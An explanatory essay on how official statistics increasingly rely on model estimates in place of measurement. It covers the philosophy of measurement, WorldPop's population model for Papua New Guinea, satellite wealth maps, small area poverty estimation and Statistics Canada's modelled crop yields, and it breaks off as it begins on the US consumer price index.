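# When Model Estimates Replace Measurement in Official Statistics and Training Data

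## What separates a measurement from an estimate?

Official statistics are figures published by national statistical offices and international bodies, such as a country's population, poverty rate, maize harvest or bread prices. Traditionally they come from measurement, with officials counting people, weighing crops and recording prices in shops. Increasingly, these bodies also publish figures for places and years in which nobody took measurements. Their statisticians calculate these figures with a model, which is a rule for getting the number they want from something known, such as an old census or a satellite image. Governments use the figures to allocate money, researchers analyse them as data, and engineers train further models on them. Whether that is a problem depends on what a measurement has that a model's output lacks, which is surprisingly hard to define.

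### Four figures for one village

Take an invented village of 240 houses whose population a government wants to know.

Suppose census enumerators knock on every door in an area and list 1,212 residents. This count is a measurement, a value that comes from observing the unit it describes.

Interviewers could instead visit 40 houses picked at random. Each sampled house stands for six in the village, a number statisticians call its weight. If the interviewers find 198 people in those 40 houses, they would put the village's population at 198 × 6 = 1,188.

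If a flood cuts the road to a village in census week, enumerators can't reach it, and the statistical office may fill in the missing count by imputation, which means working out a missing value from other values by a stated rule. For example, if the village had 1,000 people at the last census and the villages that enumerators did reach have grown by 18 percent since then, the office enters 1,180.

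If nobody has counted the village for decades, an analyst can use satellite images instead. Here they show 18,000 square metres of roof, and a model fitted to counted villages elsewhere gives one person for every 16 square metres, or 1,125 people. This is a model estimate, a value computed for one unit from other information, using a relationship learned from measured units. The imputed 1,180 is also a model estimate, because its growth rate came from other villages. Roof area is the covariate, the input from which the model predicts. Other common covariates are night-time light and distance to a road. The counts that the model learned to reproduce are its labels. Measurements used to train or check a model are called ground truth, although they contain errors of their own.

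To judge such a model, analysts usually have it predict villages with a known count and then report R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. With y for the counts, ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the average count,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect model has an R-squared of 1, and a model that predicts the average everywhere has an R-squared of 0. If village populations have a standard deviation of 600, even an R-squared of 0.7 leaves a typical error of about 330 people (600 × √0.3). R-squared is calculated only from villages that have a count, so estimates for uncounted villages don't affect it. Any of the four figures may appear in the national yearbook as an official statistic.

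### Measurements rest on models too

Philosophers of measurement now see both census counts and satellite figures as mixtures of fact and theory. Eran Tal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, describes the model-based account that has spread since the early 2000s. It distinguishes an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display or a mark on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the object, for example that its mass is 20 grams, give or take one, with a probability of 68 percent. To get from the indication to the outcome, people have to make assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings. Even a measuring rod changes length with temperature, and correcting for that requires a theory of thermal expansion. Two people who model the process differently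 can draw different outcomes from the same readings.

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms, so using one to test whether things expand as they warm seems to assume the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a 1989 reply from Allan Franklin and colleagues, who argue that an experimenter can check the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on that law. The mercury thermometer still depends on the theory, but an independent check can now reveal an error.

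The ticks on a census form are also indications. To turn them into a population count, somebody has to decide whether a son who works in the city for nine months of the year lives in the village, and what to enter for a house where nobody answered. The survey's weights require similar judgment. If nobody answers at eight of the 40 houses, the interviewers raise the weight of the other 32 from 6 to 7.5, which is right only if the eight hold as many people, on average, as the 32. That may not be true, because people who live alone are the most likely to be out at noon. Poverty is harder to measure than population. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, whom Tal cites, count it among the concepts too many-sided for a single scale to capture without loss.

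Edwards (2010) pushed the argument further for climate. *A Vast Machine*, his history of how scientists came to know the global climate, says that "without models, there are no data", and he meant this literally. Weather stations move, instruments change, and readings are plentiful in some regions and scarce in others, so scientists can produce a global temperature record only by modelling these differences. They keep revising the record, but its many versions had converged on a warming of about 0.75°C between 1900 and the time Edwards was writing. In a 2011 interview about the book, he named world population and the global economy among the other subjects to which simulation and data modelling are now central.

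Edwards was answering people who dismissed global warming as mere simulation and wanted to wait for real data, and the argument works against them. The use of a model is not enough reason to reject the satellite figure for the village. But the argument doesn't show that every figure produced with a model deserves the same trust, and Edwards says explicitly that grounding a model in data does not guarantee that it is correct.

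*Reanalyses and Observations* (Parker, 2016) examines the difference between measurements and estimates through reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Meteorologists often call the results "observations", and some of their colleagues object. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, considers four possible grounds for the objection and finds the strongest to be that people often understand the errors of reanalysis less well than those of a calibrated instrument. A thermometer comes with a stated accuracy, such as ±0.15°C, while many reanalyses came with no error range. The other three grounds are weaker. Reanalysis involves inference, but so does measuring rain with a gauge, since the reported rainfall includes a correction for drops that wind carries past the gauge. Reanalysis also relies on forecasts, which is a real difference but a harmless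 one if the forecasts are accurate. Finally, the observations alone are too sparse to determine the state of the atmosphere, so the forecast has to fill in the rest. This also matters little if the forecast is accurate, and ordinary temperature maps fill gaps between stations too, by interpolation.

In later work Parker went further and argued that a simulation can, in the right setting, deliver a measurement outcome. Her example is a thermometer in a very small cup of hot tea. The thermometer cools the tea, a simulation corrects for that, and the corrected temperature appears on a screen. *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?* (Boge 2025) rejects this view. Florian Boge imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance every state a system will take and turns a dial to match. The dial tracks the system perfectly but measures nothing, because the system does not cause it to move.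 Boge thinks simulations are similar, in that any surprise they produce comes from the model or the computer, never from the thing simulated. *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data* (Lusk 2016) argues instead that some simulation results can be as empirical and novel as familiar measurements.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Tal's entry sensibly notes that estimates of past temperatures in places without thermometers, whatever one calls them, challenge the idea that reliable evidence about an object requires observing it. Still, Boge and Parker each identify something that users of official figures can check.

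### Two tests

Boge's demand for a causal link suggests a response test: would the figure for this village have been different if the village had been different but its covariates had stayed the same? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom set a related condition for psychological tests, that variations in the attribute must cause variations in the outcome. Parker's concern with error suggests an exposure test: could an independent observation show that the figure is wrong?

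Suppose that one villager from each of a hundred houses had moved to the coast before anyone came to count, leaving the roofs unchanged.

| Figure | With 100 people gone and every roof in place | What could expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Census count: 1,212 | Falls by 100 | A second team that recounts some houses |
| Sample survey: 1,188 | Falls by about 100, depending on the houses drawn | A full count or a fresh sample |
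| Imputed value: 1,180 | Stays at 1,180 | A count, once the road reopens |
| Satellite prediction: 1,125 | Stays at 1,125 | A count, if anyone can get there |

The response test clearly separates the four. A prediction is a function of its covariates, so it doesn't change unless they do. Anything peculiar to this village that the covariates miss becomes part of the error.

This test does not draw a sharp line, however, because every instrument works through some covariate, such as the height of a mercury column. *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"* (Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa, 2017) gives a better example in the scatterometer, a satellite radar. It measures how strongly the sea surface reflects the radar signal, and scientists convert this to wind speed by an empirical relationship, much as the analyst converts roofs to people. Yet the paper classes such satellite products as observations.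 The cases differ in how much the quantity can change while the covariate stays the same. Temperature can hardly change without moving the mercury, but people can leave a house while its roof stays in place. The share of variation that R-squared leaves unexplained is a crude gauge of this difference, though it describes variation between villages and may be a poor guide to change within one. The satellite image is still a good measurement of roofs, so the prediction would also have fallen if whole families had left instead and pulled down their houses first.

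Figures that mix measurement and estimation are harder to classify. A census in which clerks imputed 20 of the 240 houses still reflects changes in the other 220. A statistician may also blend a small survey in the village with the satellite prediction, giving the survey a weight of 0.3 and the prediction 0.7. If a hundred people leave and the satellite prediction stays the same, the blended figure drops by about 30. It seems more honest to say that such a figure responds partially than to call it simply a measurement or an estimate.

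The exposure test has a different problem, which is that it depends heavily on what "could" means. Manufacturers calibrate thermometers against reference standards before shipping them. No such standard exists for the whole atmosphere, and Parker points out that if one did, there might be little need for reanalysis. The satellite prediction has the same problem, because the analyst made it when there was no count to use. Someone could in principle visit the village and count, but war or lack of money may prevent that, and a visit now can't check a prediction for ten years ago.

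A model estimate can sometimes be exposed to an independent check. One reanalysis, covering 1871 to 2011, includes error ranges, and Parker recounts how its makers compared it with land thermometers whose readings had not gone into it. The two records agreed rather well, but they differed by somewhat more than their stated error ranges allowed, which suggested that those ranges were too narrow. A census can become impossible to check if the forms are lost and the people have since moved.

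The other condition, independence, is easy to overlook. Two satellite maps that agree on 1,125 are weak evidence for that figure if both came from models trained on the same old census, because they would share its mistakes. For the same reason, researchers cannot check a reanalysis against the observations that went into it.

The response test depends on how somebody made a figure, but the result of the exposure test can change from year to year because it depends on what else exists to compare the figure with. If a census is cancelled, the satellite prediction stays the same, but there is no longer a way to find out that it is wrong. Figures that fail both tests are the worrying ones, because the village's own circumstances did not affect the number and nobody can tell.

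### One figure, three roles

Hoffman and colleagues point out that someone validating a climate model and someone choosing a site for a wind farm may use the same wind data but need different measures of its uncertainty. Well beyond weather, too, whether an error is large or small depends on how the data are used. If the census count of 1,212 is right, the satellite figure is 87 people short, which may be a large error for one use and a small one for another.

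Whether the figure of 1,125 is accurate enough depends on the rule it is used for. A ministry that posts a nurse to every village of more than 1,000 people would make the right decision with it, but one that sends a dose of vaccine for each person would leave 87 people without.

When researchers use the figure as data, it is one among thousands, and the error in this village hardly matters if errors elsewhere offset it. But errors that follow a pattern can bias the results. If predictions from roof area are too low wherever families are large, the model's error will affect the findings of a study of family size, and adding more villages will not remove it. Predictions also tend to vary less than the true values. This is called shrinkage, and it distorts comparisons between small and large villages.

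When the figure is used as a label, another model is trained to reproduce it, just as AI weather models are already trained to reproduce reanalysis data. Training then penalises the new model for correctly outputting 1,212 and rewards it for outputting 1,125. If the engineers also test the model on labels from the same source, its R-squared rises as it learns the error.

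## How does a model produce a figure for a place nobody surveyed?

Population models, wealth maps and small area estimates of poverty all take a relationship learned in surveyed places and apply it to places without a survey. They differ in where their labels come from and in how they treat variation that the covariates don't explain.

### Population from partial counts

Papua New Guinea had no recent census when its statistical office needed population figures to prepare the next one. WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) describes how a research group at the University of Southampton worked with the office to estimate them. The team had recent counts for 16,903 of the country's 32,100 census units, its smallest administrative areas, and none for the other 15,197. The recent counts served as the model's labels. Most came from a charity, Rotarians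 Against Malaria, which tries to visit every village once every three years to hand out bednets and first counts the people in each household. The rest came from the statistical office's listing of buildings in towns. Where the two sources disagreed about a unit, the team took the average. Earlier models of this kind relied on purpose-made surveys. *National population mapping from sparse survey data* (Leasure, Jochem and colleagues, 2020), for example, used surveys of 1,141 locations in Nigeria.

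The team also needed to know where the buildings were, so it used a map from the satellite company Planet. A neural network produced the map, which scores each five-metre pixel by how likely it is to contain a building. WorldPop calls the sum of these scores building intensity. In *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*, the journal paper on the same population model, Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025) point out that building intensity is not a count of buildings, although they use the two terms interchangeably.

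Trees hide many houses from satellites. In some forest areas the bednet teams had counted far more people than the visible buildings could explain. Dividing those people by too few buildings gives a density that is too high, and using that density in open country then produces too many people. So the team corrected the building intensity in stage one and predicted density only in stage two. Stage one is

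log(Bᵢ) ~ Normal(B̄ᵢ, 1/τ_B)

B̄ᵢ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ + f_struc(sᵢ) + f_t(t) + f_tp(t, p)

Here Bᵢ is the building intensity in unit i. Its logarithm varies around an expected value B̄ᵢ in a bell curve with variance 1/τ_B. The baseline is β₀, the xᵢₖ are 13 covariates such as slope, rainfall, night-time light and distance to roads, and each βₖ is the weight on one of them. The term f_struc depends on the unit's location sᵢ and pulls neighbouring units towards similar values. The other two terms adjust for the type of settlement t (urban, rural or non-village) and for that type within province p. The output is a corrected intensity B̂ᵢ for every unit in the country, and it goes into stage two:

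Yᵢ ~ Poisson(Dᵢ × B̂ᵢ)

Dᵢ ~ Gamma(α_D, β_D), with mean D̄ᵢ = α_D/β_D

log(D̄ᵢ) = β₀ + Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ + f_struc(sᵢ) + f_unstr(sᵢ) + f_t(t) + f_tp(t, p)

Yᵢ is the number of people in area i, and Dᵢ is the density, meaning people per unit of building intensity. The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for counts, and the gamma distribution keeps densities above zero. Stage two has 15 covariates and weights of its own, plus a term f_unstr for variation specific to an area and not shared with its neighbours. The population estimate is the estimated density multiplied by the estimated building intensity, ŷᵢ = D̂ᵢ × B̂ᵢ.

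In an invented example, the satellite map shows an intensity of only 400 for a forest unit. Stage one starts from a baseline of 6.9, adds 0.4 for a nearby road, subtracts 0.3 for steep slopes, adds 0.2 because the neighbouring units are built up, and subtracts 0.2 because the unit is rural. The total is 7.0, so the corrected intensity is exp(7.0), or about 1,097. The terms of stage two add up to −1.0, so the density is exp(−1.0) = 0.368, and the estimate is 0.368 × 1,097, or about 404 people. Using the uncorrected intensity would have given an estimate of 147.

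Both documents omit the exponential from their formula for B̂ᵢ, but the team almost certainly applied it in practice. A typical unit has a few hundred people, and dividing that number by a logarithm of about ten would give densities in the tens, whereas the paper reports density errors of about 0.007.

Nnanatu and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to 80 percent of the counted units and predicting the other 20 percent, repeating this until every unit had been held out once. The correlation between predicted and observed densities in the held-out units was 0.862, which corresponds to an R-squared of at most 0.74. A one-stage model without the correction had a correlation of 0.866, so the extra stage did not improve the ranking of units, but they report that it reduced relative error by about 32 percent.

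The correction warrants caution because stage one learns from the same flawed intensities it is supposed to repair. It can restore hidden houses only if places with similar covariates are visible elsewhere. In the simulations that support the method, it cut relative error by 32 to 73 percent, but the researchers hid settlements at random, whereas tree cover hides forest villages in particular.

The estimated national total was 11.78 million people, with a 95 percent interval from 11.64 to 12.03 million. The country's later census provided a test of this estimate. The interval is too narrow because the team passed only the average result of stage one to stage two, without its uncertainty. WorldPop also warns that systematic biases in the data most likely remain.

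### Wealth from satellite and phone data

A population model predicts something that enumerators can count, but a wealth model needs someone to choose a scale first. *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses a scale from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running international programme that the US government has since stopped funding. Interviewers asked 1,457,315 households in 56 countries about 15 things, including electricity, a refrigerator, a motorcycle, the type of toilet and what the floor and roof were made of. The programme combines the answers into one score, the relative wealth index, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. It then rescales the scores so that each country has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one at the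 time of its survey. The model's training labels were the average scores of 66,819 villages and urban neighbourhoods.

A score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the average household in the same country in the same year. Scores from different countries or decades aren't comparable. The index also differs from a poverty rate, which is the share of people whose consumption or income falls below a line. If everyone in a country grew richer at the same pace, the poverty rate might fall from 40 to 10 percent while the average index stayed at zero. Because a village's score is an average, two villages can both score zero even if one consists of middling households and the other is half prosperous and half destitute.

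The researchers described each 2.4-kilometre cell with 112 covariates. A hundred of these summarise satellite images. To get them, the researchers ran each image through a neural network originally trained to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion Instagram photos, then compressed the output. The other 12 include road density, elevation, rainfall and the numbers of phone towers and devices that Facebook detects through its users. The survey programme shifts village locations by up to five kilometres to protect privacy, so the researchers averaged the covariates over a block of cells around each village.

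They then fitted gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits villages into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell has more than a certain number of phone towers, and predicts the average wealth of each group. Boosting adds many trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model predicted wealth for about 19 million cells in 135 countries, 79 of which had contributed no labels.

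Chi and colleagues report that the model explained between 56 and 70 percent of the variation in wealth, depending on how they chose the test villages. The lowest figure comes from testing on a separate region of each country. Picking test villages at random inflates the figure because nearby places resemble each other. If a town covers two cells and one is in the training data, the model can match the other cell to it and reproduce the same wealth. The researchers also checked the predictions against data not used in training. R-squared was 0.72 across 979 areas in 15 censuses. In government surveys, it was 0.76 for cells in Togo but only 0.50 for cells in Nigeria.

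It is less clear whether the model beats a simpler rule. The paper simulates a programme that pays everybody in the poorest places until it has covered a quarter of the population. In Nigeria, choosing wards, the smallest administrative units, by the model's predictions classified 78 percent of households correctly. Using survey averages, and giving each unsurveyed ward the wealth of the nearest surveyed one, classified 83 percent correctly. In Togo, this nearest-neighbour rule classified 76 percent correctly and the model 73 percent. The model did better than survey averages for whole states or prefectures, which is the comparison the authors emphasise.

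*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's error from the error of using assets to stand for poverty. The study ranked Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions with a model that used phone records and satellite data. The model's ranking identified 83 percent of the quarter of divisions with the lowest asset index in the census, compared with 45 percent for night-time light alone. But the census index itself did less well at identifying consumption poverty. Only 17 of the 25 larger divisions with the highest poverty rates were also among the 25 with the lowest asset scores, so a model that predicted the index perfectly would still have missed eight. This comparison may overstate the agreement between assets and poverty, since the poverty rates were small area estimates that drew on the same census.

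Readers still need to check what the labels are when a study uses newer image models. Salas (2026) used foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, to predict poverty on a 469-metre grid and reached an R-squared of 0.683. The labels came from another model, which was fitted to census data and had an R-squared of 0.842 against official poverty figures.

### Small area estimation

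National statistical offices have used an older approach, small area estimation, for decades. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the UN Statistical Commission, uses Malawi to illustrate the problem. The country's 2019 household survey gives reliable figures for 32 districts, but these are divided into 420 smaller areas. The survey reached no household in 121 of those areas, and the median sample in the others was 32 households. If half the people in an area are poor, a random sample of 32 can only place the poverty rate between about 33 and 67 percent.

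Small area estimation "borrows strength", meaning that the estimate for a thinly surveyed area also uses the relationship between poverty and the covariates found in surveys of other areas. The covariates traditionally came from a census. When satellite data replace the census, the gain in precision is, according to the primer, about what a survey three to seven times as large would bring.

Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues (2024), in *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries*, applied the method to Chad, Guinea, Mali and Niger, whose latest censuses dated from between 2009 and 2014. Their labels are the consumption of individual households in a 2018 survey, and their covariates are satellite and map data for one-kilometre squares. The model, with some subscripts dropped, is

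ln Y = X_g β₁ + X_a β₂ + D_r β₃ + ν_a + ε

Y is consumption per person in a household. X_g holds the covariates of the household's grid square, X_a holds their averages over the whole area, and D_r marks the region. The error has two parts. The area effect ν_a is how much better or worse off everyone in area a is than the covariates predict, and ε is the household's own remaining deviation. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²_ν and σ²_ε.

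In a surveyed area, the sampled households contain information about ν_a, but a small sample may mislead. The method therefore multiplies their average deviation by a factor that grows with the number of households sampled, n_a. In its simplest form the factor is

γ_a = σ²_ν / (σ²_ν + σ²_ε/n_a)

Suppose σ²_ν is 0.05 and σ²_ε is 0.40. Then γ_a is 0.8 with 32 sampled households, 0.5 with eight, and 0 with none. If the sampled households are on average 0.10 better off on the log scale than predicted from the covariates, the estimate rises by 0.08 with 32 households and by 0.05 with eight. The estimate for an area without a survey is not adjusted and depends only on the area's covariates.

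The difference from a map of best guesses lies in the next step. Say the poverty line is 1,000 a year and the model predicts 1,200 for every household in an unsurveyed area. Comparing each best guess with the line would give a poverty rate of zero. In reality some households fall well below 1,200. So the computer draws a random area effect and a random deviation for each household, counts how many end up below the line, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. A formula gives the same answer without the draws:

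P = Φ[(ln Z − m) / √(σ²_ν(1 − γ_a) + σ²_ε)]

Z is the poverty line, m is the predicted log consumption including any area effect, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With the variances above, the formula gives a poverty rate of 39 percent in the invented area. If the prediction were 800, everyone would count as poor under the best guesses, but the formula would give a poverty rate of 63 percent.

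The covariates explained only 19 percent of the variation in household consumption in Chad and 32 percent in Niger, the best case, so most of the variation is in the simulated part. To get from grid squares to areas, Edochie and colleagues weighted each square by a modelled population estimate from the same Southampton group that worked on Papua New Guinea, so one model's output became an input to another.

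They checked the method in neighbouring Burkina Faso, which had a 2018 census. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.879 with census-based estimates in the 234 surveyed communes, and 0.457 in the 117 unsurveyed ones. The census-based estimates drew on the same household survey, which probably raised the correlation in the surveyed communes. The error ranges were more reliable than the estimates. The model's estimate of its typical error was about 8 percentage points in surveyed communes and 15 in the others, and its 95 percent intervals contained the census-based figure in 97 percent of the unsurveyed communes. Satellite wealth maps have often lacked such ranges. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) adds them by training a model to predict low and high percentiles of wealth as well as a central value.

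Recent comparisons mostly favour machine learning over traditional methods. Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, drew 100 mock surveys from the census records of each of seven countries. They fitted four methods to every mock survey and compared the predictions with the full census. One was the traditional linear model with area effects. The other three were XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees; Cubist, which fits a separate linear equation at the end of each branch of a tree; and boosted regression forests, which use one part of the data to grow trees and another to predict.

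| Average correlation with census figures | Asset index, surveyed areas | Asset index, unsurveyed areas | Poverty rate, surveyed areas | Poverty rate, unsurveyed areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional linear model | 0.866 | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.725 |
| Cubist | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.922 | 0.783 |
| XGBoost | 0.918 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.770 |
| Boosted regression forests | 0.870 | 0.787 | 0.861 | 0.665 |

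The poverty columns cover only Malawi and Tanzania. Their benchmark is also partly an estimate, because censuses do not record consumption and the researchers had to impute it from assets. All four methods understated the uncertainty in their estimates. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so 87 percent of the time for XGBoost and 78 percent for the linear model.

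Satellite data did less well in an earlier test in Mexico. *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez, 2023) treated a very large household survey as if it were a census and drew 500 samples from it. Boosted trees did about as well as the traditional maps when the covariates came from the census, but did poorly with publicly available map and satellite data alone. The two results may be compatible. The Mexican test described whole municipalities by their averages, while the seven-country test used several hundred covariates for groups of villages, which preserves more detail.

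The Mexican study also identified a problem with the usual way of scoring such maps. Researchers often compare predictions with noisy survey averages for small areas, so the score can favour the wrong method. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, which summarises the study, adds that correlations do not reflect a constant bias. If a model put every poverty rate ten points too high, the correlation between its estimates and the true rates would not change. R-squared also misses this bias when researchers calculate it by squaring the correlation, but not when they calculate it from the sum of squared errors.

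### What all three methods assume

Each method treats a surveyed and an unsurveyed place with the same covariates as alike. In symbols, with y for the quantity of interest and x for the covariates,

E(y | x, surveyed) = E(y | x, not surveyed).

Surveyed and unsurveyed places can differ in any way that the model's covariates capture. For instance, unsurveyed villages can be more remote, as long as remoteness is a covariate and has the same effect in both kinds of place. Small area estimation also requires the variation that the covariates don't explain to be similar in both, because it estimates that variation from surveyed places.

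The fall in accuracy in Burkina Faso's unsurveyed communes does not by itself prove that the assumption fails, because those estimates also had no local households to adjust them. Merfeld and colleagues separated the two effects in their seven-country test. XGBoost's average error on the asset index was 0.024 higher in areas without a survey, but the gap shrank to 0.010 when they compared the same area across mock surveys that happened to include or miss it. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the kind of area that surveys tend to miss, usually one with fewer people.

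Estimates are less accurate far from the places that supplied the training data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, lists a 2025 study of Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda in which R-squared was 0.72 to 0.78 within the countries used for training and 0.40 to 0.54 outside them. Places that differ from their surroundings are also hard to predict. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found errors 10.8 percent higher in divisions whose wealth was unlike that of their neighbours. Better models may not help much where errors are largest. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping*, found that models with spatial terms were more accurate overall but improved only marginally in the areas where predictions had been worst.

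The usual accuracy figures can't show whether the assumption holds, because every held-out test village was surveyed. Mock surveys drawn from a census avoid this problem, but they leave areas out at random. Real surveys also leave places out because the road is impassable, the money has run out or there is fighting. These conditions can change the relationship the model relies on. For example, fighting can empty a village but leave its roofs in place.

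## Why do official bodies publish estimates in place of measurements, and can users tell?

Statistical offices publish model estimates for places nobody can reach, but also for places where a survey was already running. Crop yields in Canada are a useful example of the second case because Canada still asks farmers about their actual harvest every November and can compare the estimates with their answers.

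### Crop yields in Canada

Statistics Canada traditionally surveyed farmers about their crops six times a year. Three of the surveys asked about yield, the harvest per acre. In July and September farmers reported the yield they expected, and in November the yield they had obtained. In 2015 the agency published modelled yields two to three weeks before the September survey results, and in 2016 it dropped that survey. Reichert, Bédard and colleagues describe the model in *Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data* (2016) and call this the first time any statistical agency had replaced a field crop survey in this way.

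One of the model's inputs was a satellite index of plant health, the normalized difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

The two terms are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared. A field that reflects 50 percent of the near-infrared and 8 percent of the red scores 0.72, while bare soil that reflects 30 and 20 percent scores 0.2. The office had weekly values going back to 1987. It added weather records from 416 stations and used them to calculate covariates such as total rainfall and accumulated warmth.

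The model also used farmers' forecasts from the July survey. According to The Western Producer's *Model-based forecasting debuts* (2015), the office had planned to switch in 2014, but the model was not accurate enough until the statisticians added the July answers. In effect, the model adjusted the farmers' July forecasts for the weather and plant growth since then.

The labels were the November yields. Each farming region supplies one label per crop per year, so in 2015 a regional model had at most 28 labels to learn from and 80 candidate covariates. With that many candidates, an ordinary regression can match every past harvest exactly and still predict the next one badly. The office therefore selected covariates with LASSO, a method that chooses the weights β to minimise

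Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣ|β|

The first sum is the squared error of the predicted November yields in past years. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A covariate that reduces the error by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The statisticians kept at most five covariates and then re-estimated their weights with a robust regression, which gives less influence to years that fit badly.

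In 2015, farmers answered the September and November surveys as usual, so the model and the survey it was about to replace could both be compared with the final yields.

| Crop | Model, % difference from November | September survey, % difference from November |
|---|---|---|
| Barley | −11.0 | −8.0 |
| Canary seed | −16.8 | −21.8 |
| Canola | −17.3 | −18.3 |
| Corn for grain | −4.0 | −8.9 |
| Dry peas | −10.0 | −2.1 |
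| Durum wheat | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Flaxseed | −11.9 | −9.3 |
| Lentils | −17.3 | −10.5 |
| Mixed grain | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Mustard seed | −15.4 | −13.1 |
| Oats | −7.1 | −7.4 |
| Rye | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Soybeans | −0.5 | −5.1 |
| Spring wheat | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Winter wheat | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The model was closer for seven crops, the survey was closer for seven, and they tied on durum wheat. The average error across the 15 crops, ignoring its direction, was 8.9 percent for the model and 8.4 percent for the survey. Both errors were larger than the five percent that the office had reported from its tests of the model, and both sets of estimates were too low for most crops. The model's estimate for canola, for example, was 32.6 bushels per acre, while the November figure was 39.4.

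An error of that size did not breach the office's publication rules, which allow a modelled yield if its coefficient of variation (its uncertainty relative to its size) is no more than 10 percent. Reichert and colleagues equate that limit with a difference of up to about 25 percent from the November yield. They also compared the two methods from 1987 to 2015 and found them similar overall, although the model's worst errors were larger.

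The September survey that the model replaced was itself a set of forecasts, not a measurement, because farmers answered before much of the harvest was in. The model's predictions were about as accurate as the farmers'.

The office replaced its September survey with model estimates mostly for practical reasons. The survey meant phoning more than 9,000 farmers, and *The Evolution of the Use of Satellite and Administrative Data* (Nkwimi Tchahou, Mohl and colleagues, 2022) puts the saving from dropping it at about $150,000, or roughly $17 per farmer. The office also had an internal goal of surveying Canadians less. "The less contact we get with farmers makes everyone happier," its analyst Frédéric Bédard told The Western Producer.

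From 2020 modelled yields replaced those of the July survey as well, according to Statistics Canada's *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025). This removed one of the original model's inputs. For Manitoba and Saskatchewan, the office switched to a new model that does not use the July forecasts and draws on records from provincial crop insurers. It works with individual parcels of land, can use more than five covariates, and uses as labels the yields that farmers report to the insurer after the harvest. In 2022 the office was still using the original model for the other provinces while it waited for enough years of insurance records. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues do not explain what replaced the July forecasts there. By 2025 the office was referring readers to documentation for a model that combines satellite, weather and insurance data.

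The November survey therefore no longer supplies the labels everywhere. It still provides the final yields that replace the modelled ones each December, and the office judges the model against it. In nine years of estimates for Manitoba, the new model's July yields were much closer to the November figures than the July survey's were, and its September yields were about as close as the September survey's. Dropping the farmers' forecasts does not seem to have reduced accuracy in ordinary years.

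Insurance records also have gaps. When a parcel contains several crops, the satellite data can't show which plants belong to which crop, so the statisticians keep only parcels where one crop covers at least 90 percent of the land. In Manitoba this excludes about two-thirds of the parcels and half the sown acreage. The excluded parcels generally had lower yields, and the office adjusts its estimates for that. It assumes that uninsured crops have yields similar to insured ones.

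Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues write that the model "struggles" in extreme cases such as the severe drought of 2021, but they give no figures. In such cases, a farmer who can see that the crop has failed has better information than the model. Few past harvests resemble a severe drought, and a robust regression may give those few less influence, which could help explain the difficulty.

For British Columbia and the four Atlantic provinces, which account for 2 to 4 percent of national totals, the office's August production figures use even less information about the current season. The office multiplies the area seeded this year by the share of seeded land that farmers harvested over the last three years, and then by the average yield of those years, so crop damage from a hailstorm in July would not change the result.

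### Places that enumerators could not reach

Canada could have kept its September survey, but statistical offices elsewhere adopted estimates because enumerators could not reach the people they needed to count. WorldPop's *New National Statistics*, the modellers' own account of their work with governments, describes several cases.

Before its 2022 census, Mali mapped the country and collected population counts, but officials could not enter some areas. A model trained on counts from the other areas estimated how many people lived in the missing ones, and the statistical office used the counts and estimates together to plan the census. An error in the estimates might have led the office to send too few enumerators to a district, but the estimates were meant to help officials count the population.

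Burkina Faso's preliminary census results included modelled counts for areas in the north and east that enumerators could not enter in late 2019 because of insecurity. Anyone who uses those results as ground truth needs to know which areas enumerators covered.

South Sudan's last census was in 2008, before independence, and many people have since fled their homes. WorldPop helped organise new counts in sample areas and fitted a model to those counts. The government approved the resulting estimates, and according to WorldPop, they are still used as official statistics.

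### Missing prices in the United States

The US consumer price index, for example, mixes measurements and estimates in one figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles it each month from roughly 100,000 prices of goods and services and about 8,000 rents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). The BLS sorts the prices into cells, each covering one kind of item in one area, such as bread in Philadelphia.

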